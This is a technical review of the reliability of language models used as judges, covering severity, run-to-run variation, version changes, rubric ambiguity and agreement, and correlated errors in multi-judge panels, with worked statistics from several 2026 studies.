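Newer models show the same problem when they judge many different answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used 23 pairs of AI systems for which human voters had a clear preference. For every pair, 100 or fewer human votes were enough to identify the preferred system. GPT-6 Luna failed to reach the human result on 16 pairs at any number of verdicts tested, Opus 5.5 failed on 8 and Sonnet 5.5 on 6. In those cases, the judges favoured the other system or had almost no preference. The older Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts to reach the human result on 22 of the pairs.

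### Sampling temperature

Temperature strongly affects how much a judge's scores vary between runs, but has very little effect on how harshly it scores. Sunkavalli compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for eleven judges, and no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of these judges' variance between runs.

Both results make sense if a judge is choosing between neighbouring scores. Suppose it gives an essay a 7 with 60% probability and a 6 with 40%. Sampling produces an average of 6.6, while temperature 0 always produces the more likely score, 7. On another essay, the more likely score may be the lower one. Over hundreds of essays these differences mostly cancel, so temperature 0 removes the variation between runs but barely changes the average.

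Even at temperature 0, a judge's verdicts usually still vary between runs. How often they vary differs by judge, so it is part of a judge's fingerprint too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and counted how often two runs gave different verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

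The likely cause is rounding, though Ayyagari offers this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. Cloud services process requests in varying batches, which can change the order. When two verdicts are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model gives.

Repeatability also depends on what the judge compares. In the main experiment, Haiku compared ten models' answers with those of an old GPT-4 model. In a pilot, it compared answers from two Gemini models, and its flip rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main experiment. The pilot also collected verdicts as free text, which may explain part of the increase.

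### Reworded rubrics

Sunkavalli reworded the essay rubric in each language without changing its meaning and checked whether the judges kept the same order of severity. Kendall's tau (τ) was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. It is the share of judge pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Eleven judges form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, three pairs swapped order in Portuguese and twelve in English.

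The order of the judges in English probably changed partly because many of them had similar average scores. On the English set for which Sunkavalli reports the spread under both wordings, the averages of nine of the eleven judges fell within a range of 7% of the scale, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge was more stable than the order, falling from 33% of the scale to 26% under the new wording. The judges therefore still differed in severity, but their exact order was unreliable.

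Changing what the rubric asks for has a larger effect. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five competency scores, judges' severity shifted by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points out of 1,000. The size and direction of the shift varied by judge, so no single correction would work for all of them.

Pairwise verdicts are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried a second prompt on ten questions with each of two judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. With only 20 trials per prompt, some close majorities could have changed by chance. The second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

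### New model versions

All five version changes in the essay audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain. Sunkavalli checked this with a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two versions' scores on randomly chosen essays and records how large a shift appears by chance. The last column of the table gives agreement with the human scores, measured with a form of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones.

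| Version change | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

The two Sonnet updates went in opposite directions, so you can't predict the next shift from the last one. Agreement rose in the two cases where the judge became more lenient, unsurprisingly, since those judges had been too harsh. Sunkavalli used models on a cloud platform, where the provider may change the surrounding software together with the model, so the audit couldn't separate the effects of the two.

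Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using open models whose weights they could hold constant. They had old and new versions from three model families score machine learning research proposals, and each family changed differently.

Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. The change was mainly in severity and was similar for weak, middling and strong proposals.

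The average score hardly changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but Gemma 4 was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The ranking of proposals also changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.51 between the two versions, compared with 0.68 to 0.82 between repeated runs of one version in the Qwen and Gemma families. Using more of the scale could explain the more extreme scores, but not the change in ranking. That change fits the different priorities that Cao and colleagues found in the two Gemma versions.

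Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, but its scores did not reflect that assessment. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, but the same change had no effect on version 3.1. On code reviews, version 3.2's scores still separated good work from bad. The habit therefore depended on the combination of version, prompt and task.

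These three families can't show how often each kind of change occurs. Another test with OpenAI models suggests that the size of even a simple change in severity depends on the material. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a set of 48 proposals and by 0.73 on a larger pool.

Accuracy can stay almost the same when a judge is replaced. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They used three datasets of pairwise comparisons and one of pointwise labels. The pairwise data gave 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in the same family.

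After correction for multiple tests, only two comparisons showed a significant difference, both between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four releases.

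The MiniMax result is consistent with the shifts in essay scores, because pairwise verdicts can't show a change in severity. Two versions can also be equally accurate but give different verdicts. If a new version corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, its accuracy is the same but 100 verdicts have changed.

Updates can also change repeatability. Ayyagari found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory judgments less often than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard (3.6% against 5.2%). But Sonnet 4.6 was less stable on the first turns of MT-Bench, where the higher-scoring of two models changed between runs in 14.7% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Sonnet 4.5.

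### Which habits belong to the model?

The essay audit makes it possible to compare most of these changes on one scale:

| What changes | Effect on a judge's average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Another run over all 977 essays | about 2 points (estimated from the noise variance) |
| Temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 | at most 9 points |
| New model version | 19 to 133 points |
| One overall score instead of five | up to about 140 points (converted from standard deviations) |

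Severity is therefore a property of a particular version using a particular rubric. A large difference between two versions will probably remain after a paraphrase, but a small one may not. Even large differences hold only for similar material, as Llama 3.3 70B's results in the two languages showed.

Preferences for particular qualities and use of the scale are also specific to a model version, since Gemma's ranking and Mistral's spread of scores changed with an update. Mistral's results show that scale use can also depend on the prompt and the task. It is less clear whether preferences persist when the prompt is reworded. Cao and colleagues found that weights were stable across items, but with the model and instructions unchanged.

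A fingerprint therefore belongs to a particular model version, not to a product name such as "Claude Sonnet". Nasser's classifier easily separated two GPT versions, which fits this conclusion. A classifier trained on one version's scores might fail to recognise the next version.

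## Does a clearer rubric make judges agree, and does agreement make them right?

Judges that use the same rubric may disagree because they read it differently or because they have different priorities. The rubric for the kettle answers reserves a 9 or 10 for an answer that is correct and complete. The word "complete" is ambiguous. One judge may apply it to an answer that tells the customer who pays for the repair, while another also expects the steps for making a claim. Two other judges may agree on what an answer contains but differ on how many points to deduct for a missing step. Cao and colleagues found a similar difference in priorities over the workout plans.

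If judges disagree because the rubric is ambiguous, a more specific rubric should raise agreement, and rewriting the clauses they read differently should raise it most. If they disagree because their priorities differ, a precise definition of "complete" should change little, because judges can apply the same definition and still weigh it differently. But a rubric can also fix the weights, for example by deducting two points for each missing step. That raises agreement even when judges have different priorities, so a rise in agreement doesn't always show that ambiguity was the cause. Neither explanation implies that the judges will become more accurate.

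### Criteria with high and low agreement

Agreement can vary enormously between criteria in the same rubric. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two systems that answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. One system retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had compiled from them. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria:

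| Criterion | Intraclass correlation | Rank correlation | Gemini's average minus GPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting findings across papers | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.19 |
| Organisation | 0.452 | 0.653 | 1.12 |
| Noting conflicting findings | 0.247 | 0.406 | 1.50 |
| Groundedness | 0.041 | 0.035 | 2.27 |

Only the criterion at the top can be checked by counting, since it requires findings from at least two papers. To score groundedness, or how well the claims trace back to the sources, a judge has to form an overall impression of the answer. The judges disagreed about both the ranking and the level of groundedness.

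Yes-or-no criteria can produce high agreement on a large scale. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI agents review design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and judges check whether each review makes the points that the projects' own experts made. Three judges from different companies each gave three verdicts on 39,698 pairs of a review and a criterion. Fleiss's kappa was 0.836, and all nine verdicts matched in 85.8% of cases. Some of this agreement is between verdicts from the same judge, which make up nine of the 36 pairs of verdicts in each case. But even if every judge had repeated itself perfectly, the kappa between different judges would be about 0.78.

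Itemised rubrics also produced more agreement than a general scale in a benchmark of Korean court cases. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, had ten models judge predictions of how a court would rule. Using the itemised rubric, the judges checked separately whether a prediction covered each legal issue in the case and resolved it as the court had. Using the general scale, they scored the whole prediction from 0 to 10. Every judge agreed more with the others when it used the itemised rubric.

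### Why these comparisons do not isolate the wording

Cochran's criteria differ in how widely the scores spread, as well as in how concrete they are. Each judge's averages for the two systems were more than 4 points apart on connecting findings, but less than 2 points apart on groundedness. The wider spread on connecting findings would probably have raised its intraclass correlation even if the judges had scored both criteria equally carefully. Gemini also scored nearly all the wiki's answers close to 10, which left little variation for the other judge to match.

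Cochran partly checked for this by calculating how far apart each judge placed the two systems on each question, then correlating the two judges' results. This removes the average gap between the systems. The correlation was 0.705 for connecting findings and between 0.30 and 0.32 for the other criteria. The gap therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, though 13 questions are too few to be sure. Cochran suggests that rewriting the same criterion at several levels of specificity would be a better test.

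SLR-Eval did not compare its rubric with a vaguer one. A model first screened the draft criteria for whether a judge could answer them with yes or no, and the researchers then revised, split, merged or dropped 24% of the drafts before the judging. The high agreement therefore comes partly from selecting suitable criteria.

In the legal benchmark, the itemised rubric required a separate judgment on every issue, so errors could average out. Five of its ten points also depended on whether the prediction matched the court's final order, which is easy to check. Because those points were all-or-nothing, they spread the scores widely, which raises alpha.

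One experiment suggests that giving judges the same qualities to score increases agreement more than giving them the same detailed criteria. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts by two models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at about 0.24. When the researchers named five dimensions, such as content and style, but let each judge write the criteria, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Sharing a complete rubric raised the correlation by 0.06 for one model's texts and lowered it by 0.05 for the other's.

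The same rubric edit can raise one judge's agreement with people and lower another's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added three examples and extra context to criteria for marking essays. On one set of essays, agreement with human raters about word choice (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.452 to 0.554 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.547 to 0.507 for Llama 3.1 70B. Across their tests, representative examples and context tended to raise agreement with people. An experiment that edits disputed clauses therefore needs a control in which undisputed clauses receive the same kind of edits.

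### Han and Kim's experiment

Han and Kim (2026) ran such an experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment*, with five judges from three providers (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). They used three datasets with human labels: 400 news summaries from SummEval, which experts had rated on four qualities; 1,000 medical items from HealthBench, where physicians had decided whether a response met a criterion; and 360 conversational replies from USR Topical-Chat, which annotators had rated on six qualities.

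An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into separate clauses. Each of HealthBench's 34 criteria counted as one clause. The researchers set aside a fifth of the material for this procedure, and the judges passed or failed each item in it on every clause. For each quality, the researchers selected the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to five and never more than half. The editor rewrote each selected clause after seeing the items that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. If all five judges agreed in passing some items on a clause and failing others, the new version also included up to two pairs of these items as examples. The procedure used no human labels.

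On the remaining material, all five judges scored every item with six versions of the rubric:

- the benchmark's original instructions
- a published judging method
- a single rewrite by the editor, made without information about disagreements
- the original rubric as a list of clauses
- the list with the disputed clauses rewritten
- the list with an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, rewritten in the same way

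In the list version, a simple program was meant to check any clause it could, but the editor found no such clause among the 75. The experiment took 129,770 requests in total. Han and Kim had fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, in their own version-controlled files rather than an outside registry. They would count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

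The table shows the results of rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with rewriting other clauses | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
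| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Clarifying the disputed clauses made the judges agree more on SummEval, and clarifying other clauses did not. The editor added examples to 12 of the 23 disputed clauses and 16 of the 23 others, so examples can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that ambiguity caused some of the disagreement. The effect was modest, however. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, so observed disagreement relative to chance fell by about a sixth. The remaining disagreement could come from noise, the judges' different priorities or ambiguity that the editor didn't resolve.

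The judges' agreement with the experts on SummEval did not detectably change. The interval rules out a large improvement but not a small one, and Han and Kim didn't test whether the two versions were equivalent. On all three datasets, rewriting the other clauses gave slightly better agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones. None of those differences was significant, so they are at most weak evidence that editing for consensus can do harm.

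No change on HealthBench or USR met the criteria for an effect. Two intervals in the table exclude zero, for people on HealthBench and for alpha on USR, but neither change remained significant after correction for the nine planned tests. The HealthBench result is weak evidence about clarification in general, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items. To raise alpha by 0.05 over the whole set, the edits would have needed to raise it by about 0.33 on those items. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities.

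The editor and three of the five judges are Claude models, so the editor may have chosen wording that Claude models read alike. If so, the gain on SummEval should have been larger among the Claude judges. Average agreement rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges, a smaller gain than among the three small judges, which come from different providers and rose from 0.578 to 0.654. Haiku belongs to both groups, so this comparison isn't decisive, but it gives no sign that the gain was peculiar to Claude.

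### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose five judges split 3 to 2 over what "complete" means, and an editor writes the majority's reading into the rubric. All five judges then agree. The proportion who apply the term as human experts do rises from 60% to 100% if the experts share the majority's reading, but falls from 40% to zero if they share the minority's. If the two cases are equally likely, the edit doesn't change accuracy on average. In either case, a majority vote of the panel gives the same verdict before and after the edit. Human labels are needed to determine which case applies.

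Judges can also agree on a plain mistake. While checking their set-up, Han and Kim tested a HealthBench criterion that passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. They wrote a response made up entirely of requests for more information, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna passed it. Haiku correctly explained why the response should fail, but then treated failing as meeting the criterion.

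A more general pattern is that judges converge on a cue to which people give less weight. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for it in 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges had scored every answer. The table gives the average correlation between two scorers of each kind:

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
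|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Absence of invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

For acceptable language, two judges agree as well as two people do, but a judge and a person agree much less. Noise alone can't produce this. If judges and people were measuring the same thing with independent noise, a judge and a person would correlate at about 0.36 too. A standard correction for noise estimates how closely the judges' shared opinion follows the people's shared opinion:

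$$r_{\text{shared}} = \frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\, r_{HH}}}$$

Here *J* stands for a judge and *H* for a human, so the numerator is the last column of the table. The result is 0.58 for acceptable language, 0.67 for invented content and 0.83 for meeting the task's requirements, the only one of the three with a verifiable answer. On the more subjective qualities, what the judges' scores have in common only partly matches what the human scores have in common.

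Averaging more judges removes their individual noise but keeps whatever they share. Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that, on acceptable language, the average score from an unlimited panel of similar judges would correlate at about 0.40 with the average of two people, compared with 0.43 for a third person. On invented content, the figures are 0.43 and 0.44. On both criteria, the panel would come close to matching one human rater, but adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't close the gap. On meeting the task's requirements, two judges were enough to do better than one person.

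Song and colleagues describe what a shared cue might look like. One text in their study was a pitch to investors for a company planning to sell school tutoring in China, where a 2021 policy had banned the business. All three judges gave it more than 9 out of 10, and their comments praised its formatting, tone and growth figures. The researchers then had the judges list relevant knowledge and likely biases and create their own rubrics before scoring. GPT-5.1 now gave the pitch 3.7 and Claude 6.5, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. Agreement fell because some of the judges' scores now took the ban into account.

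Song and colleagues conclude that much of the consensus between judges is based on surface features. The pitch is a convincing example, but the overall evidence is weaker. Asking for background knowledge lowered the average correlation between judges by 0.22 for one model's texts and 0.14 for another's. But the judges were also using different rubrics by then, so we would expect some loss of agreement even if the original consensus had been sound. Agreement rose in education and academic writing. The study has no human scores, so it can't show which method was more accurate.

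Judges can agree with each other more than with people without sharing a mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found this pattern on all seven of their datasets with graded criteria. Six of these had several human raters, and on four of the six, the judges matched the human labels at least as well as one human rater matched the others. Noisy human labels could explain much of the pattern on those four.

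The results were different for essays by language learners, where agreement averaged 0.38 between judges but only 0.18 between judges and human labels. Human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the three main language models put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubric didn't state, although their data can't rule out other causes. If they are right, a clearer rubric could improve accuracy, but someone would have to find out what the conventions were.

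### What agreement is good for

Judges must agree whenever their scores have to be interchangeable, as when a developer splits 10,000 answers among five judges to save time or replaces a judge that a provider has withdrawn. If the judges interpret the rubric differently, an answer's score depends on which judge scored it. A clearer rubric reduces this problem even if the judges' scores are no closer to the experts' than before.

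Low agreement also limits how accurate judges can be. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of items, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Comparing judges can therefore reveal errors without human labels, but it can't detect errors that the judges share.

In SLR-Eval, agreement and accuracy did go together. Two people checked 852 of the criterion verdicts and agreed with each other on 89.6% of them. A single verdict by a judge matched a person's 89.9% of the time, and where both people agreed, the majority of the nine verdicts matched theirs 95.8% of the time. The projects' experts had already settled which points mattered, so the judges only had to recognise them in a review. The legal benchmark also has a fixed reference, but its judges matched people less closely. Alpha was 0.87 between two groups of lawyers and 0.62 to 0.74 between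 the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges. The judges tended to accept a related legal concept as equivalent where the lawyers did not.

Another way to use disagreement is to drop the criteria on which judges most often disagree, as *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did without consulting human labels. On a legal benchmark, the kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and the human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743. The higher figure covers only the criteria that remained, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Han and Kim's result. Those criteria may be easier for everyone to judge, and the final score no longer reflects what the discarded ones measured. Across individual criteria, agreement between judges correlated only weakly with agreement with the human labels (0.127). The judges still gave positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

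Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. For the kettle rubric, that would involve asking the shop whether a complete answer must include the steps for making a claim.

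## How can judges disagree in their scores and still make the same mistakes?

Judges can give an answer different scores and still share many mistakes, so averaging their scores or counting their votes often cancels fewer errors than a developer might expect from their disagreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges whose agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.55, below the customary minimum of 0.667. Together, they carried only about as much information as two judges with independent errors.

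Both findings can be true because agreement and shared error are different quantities. Alpha measures how much the judges' scores agree, which you can calculate without knowing the correct answers. Errors are correlated if different judges tend to depart from the gold labels on the same items, so measuring that correlation requires gold labels. We therefore can't tell from Nasser's alpha of 0.042 whether the nine judges in that study made the same mistakes.

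### How unrelated scores can have related errors

Suppose the quality of the items has a variance of 1. Each judge ignores quality and returns a random number, also with a variance of 1, that is unrelated to the other judges' numbers. The judges' agreement is 0. But if *q* is an item's quality and *n* is judge *j*'s random number, both measured from their averages, the judge's error is

$$\text{error}_j = n_j - q$$

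Every judge's error on that item contains the same −*q*. The errors of any two judges therefore have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 each, so their correlation is 0.5. None of the judges notices how good an answer is, so they all tend to score excellent answers too low and terrible ones too high.

Most real judges notice some of the quality. If a judge's score is *aq* + *n*, where *a* is the share of quality that it picks up, then

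$$\text{agreement} = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + 1} \qquad \text{error correlation} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{(1-a)^2 + 1}$$

| Share of quality picked up | Agreement | Error correlation | Average of very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | The true quality |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The right order, with half the spread |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | The same score for every item |

In this model, the judges that agree least share the most error. Agreement can also rise with shared error, as when all the judges reward length. So we can't infer from high or low agreement how correlated the judges' errors are.

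The judges with *a* = 0.5 show that correlated errors don't always distort a ranking. Their errors correlate at 0.2 because they all score good answers too low and bad ones too high, but the average of many such judges still ranks the answers perfectly. The shared error would, however, make a pass mark unreliable.

Judges can also disagree on labels and both be wrong, for example by choosing "follows" and "contradicts" when the right label is "neutral". On yes-or-no verdicts, though, two judges that are both wrong must agree, so low raw agreement limits how many errors they can share.

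### Different severity and a common bias

Two judges can rank items the same way but have low agreement because one is much more lenient. In the earlier example, the two judges' scores always differed by 3 points, and their alpha was 0.05. Whatever the gold labels are, the more lenient judge's error on each item is the other judge's error plus 3. The two sets of errors therefore correlate perfectly, as long as the errors vary across items, and if one judge puts two items in the wrong order, so does the other.

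Judges can also differ widely in severity and still mostly err in the same direction. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human reference, and the average across all twelve was about 88 points below it, out of 1,000. Rao and Callison-Burch compared human raters with three LLM judges and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. On six of seven datasets with graded criteria, all four gave lower scores on average than the people did.

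Correlation ignores constant offsets, so the correlation between judges' errors doesn't detect this kind of bias. If every judge scored 88 points too low and their errors were otherwise independent, the error correlation would be zero, but a panel of any size would still score 88 points too low. The panel's average error is therefore worth checking separately.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out how often a majority vote is right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions. There are two options, every voter picks exactly one, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. If each of *k* voters is right with probability *p* and *k* is odd, the majority is right with probability

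$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

If each judge is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78.4% of the time and a panel of nine 90.1%. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100%.

The formula multiplies the judges' individual probabilities, which is valid only if one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If nine copies of one judge always vote alike, they are right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy.

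Much less dependence than that can spoil the result. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on straightforward items, which make up three quarters of the total, and 40% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, and the judges vote independently within each kind of item. But a panel of nine is now right 80.2% of the time instead of 90.1%. As more judges are added, the panel's accuracy eventually falls towards 75%, because a very large panel gets nearly all the straightforward items right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

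*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves a related result for three voters that are each right more than half the time. Under a standard model of correlated votes, as the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 1, the majority's accuracy falls steadily from that of three independent voters to that of a single voter. In the study, three models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made trading calls, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was 59.9% accurate, about the same as a single model, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

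Panels with correlated errors can still be useful. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at city council meetings using one model in three set-ups, which differed in the examples and surrounding audio the model received. The set-ups were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% accurate. A majority vote was 87.7% accurate, one percentage point better than the best set-up, whereas three independent voters with the same accuracies would have reached about 94.3%.

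### The effective number of judges

One way to express how much a panel loses to correlation is to ask how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance formula behind the answer. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of *k* judges is

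$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of *n* independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here ρ̄ is the average error correlation over all pairs of judges. The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble one another.

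For nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13, so the effective number of judges is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ̄, which is about 2.6 here, so a thousand such judges would be worth less than three independent ones.

The effective number measures how much there is to gain from averaging, compared with one judge of the same quality, not how good the panel is. An unlimited panel of the random judges described earlier has an effective number of 2, since their errors correlate at 0.5, even though it gives every item the same score. The effective number also ignores any average error that the judges share. *Unanimously Bullish* points out that the correlations between pairs of voters don't fully determine how often a majority of three is right, because that also depends on how often all three are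 right together.

### Kohli's nine judges

Kohli used nine models from seven families as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. MNLI and SNLI use three labels (follows, contradicts or neither), while AlphaNLI asks for the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item has labels from 100 people, and the most common label serves as the gold label. The judges also chose the better of two answers for 1,000 items from RewardBench, a preference benchmark.

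To predict how well an independent panel would do, Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses each label with the others, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated judges that vote independently at those rates. Each simulated judge is as accurate as the real one, and the simulation accounts for some items being harder for all the judges, to the extent that human disagreement reflects that difficulty.

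| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
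| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.577 | not reported |

The abstract gives the shortfall as 8 to 22 points, which covers the three inference datasets but leaves out the 6.8 points on RewardBench. The shortfall is smaller where the panel is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to remove. A smaller shortfall doesn't mean that the judges are more independent, since RewardBench has both the smallest shortfall and the highest error correlation.

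On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, although independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges all chose the same label on 319 items, which were the 290 they got right and 29 of the 51 they got wrong. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, which lowers their agreement even though all nine were wrong.

Unanimity was therefore a much weaker sign of correctness than it seems. Of the unanimous verdicts, 29 (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. The mistakes also tended toward one label, "contradicts". The panel wrongly chose it for about half of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, though it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

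Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 barely changed the effective number on MNLI, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli takes this as a sign that the judges' reasoning leads them to the same mistakes, though the experiment didn't examine the reasoning itself.

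Kohli also correctly emphasises that the panel hardly ever beat its best member, but identifying the best of the nine judges requires gold labels. For a developer without labels, an average judge is a more useful comparison. On MNLI, the nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the vote gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random.

### Could disputed labels explain the result?

The gold labels are a clear weak point. Suppose the first statement is "The shop repaired the kettle" and the second is "The kettle works". Some people would say that the second follows from the first, and others would disagree. If 48 people choose one label and 45 choose another, all nine judges could side with the 45 for good reasons, and the study would still record nine errors on the same item. This would inflate the error correlation. Kohli also made such items fairly common by sampling equally from items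 with low, medium and high human disagreement.

Some of the shared errors are probably of this kind. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third. On 22 of the 51 (a separate count from the 22 on which the judges split), fewer than half of the people had chosen the gold label. On average, 35.3% of people chose the panel's answer, so these mistakes were often defensible.

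But disputed labels can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number rose only to 2.67. It was even lower on RewardBench, which has more clear-cut right answers. On RewardBench, though, all nine judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, which could make them err together. That can't happen on MNLI and SNLI, where the judges don't choose between two answers. So the effective number is low both where labels are disputed and where position bias is possible, but neither problem occurs in both settings.

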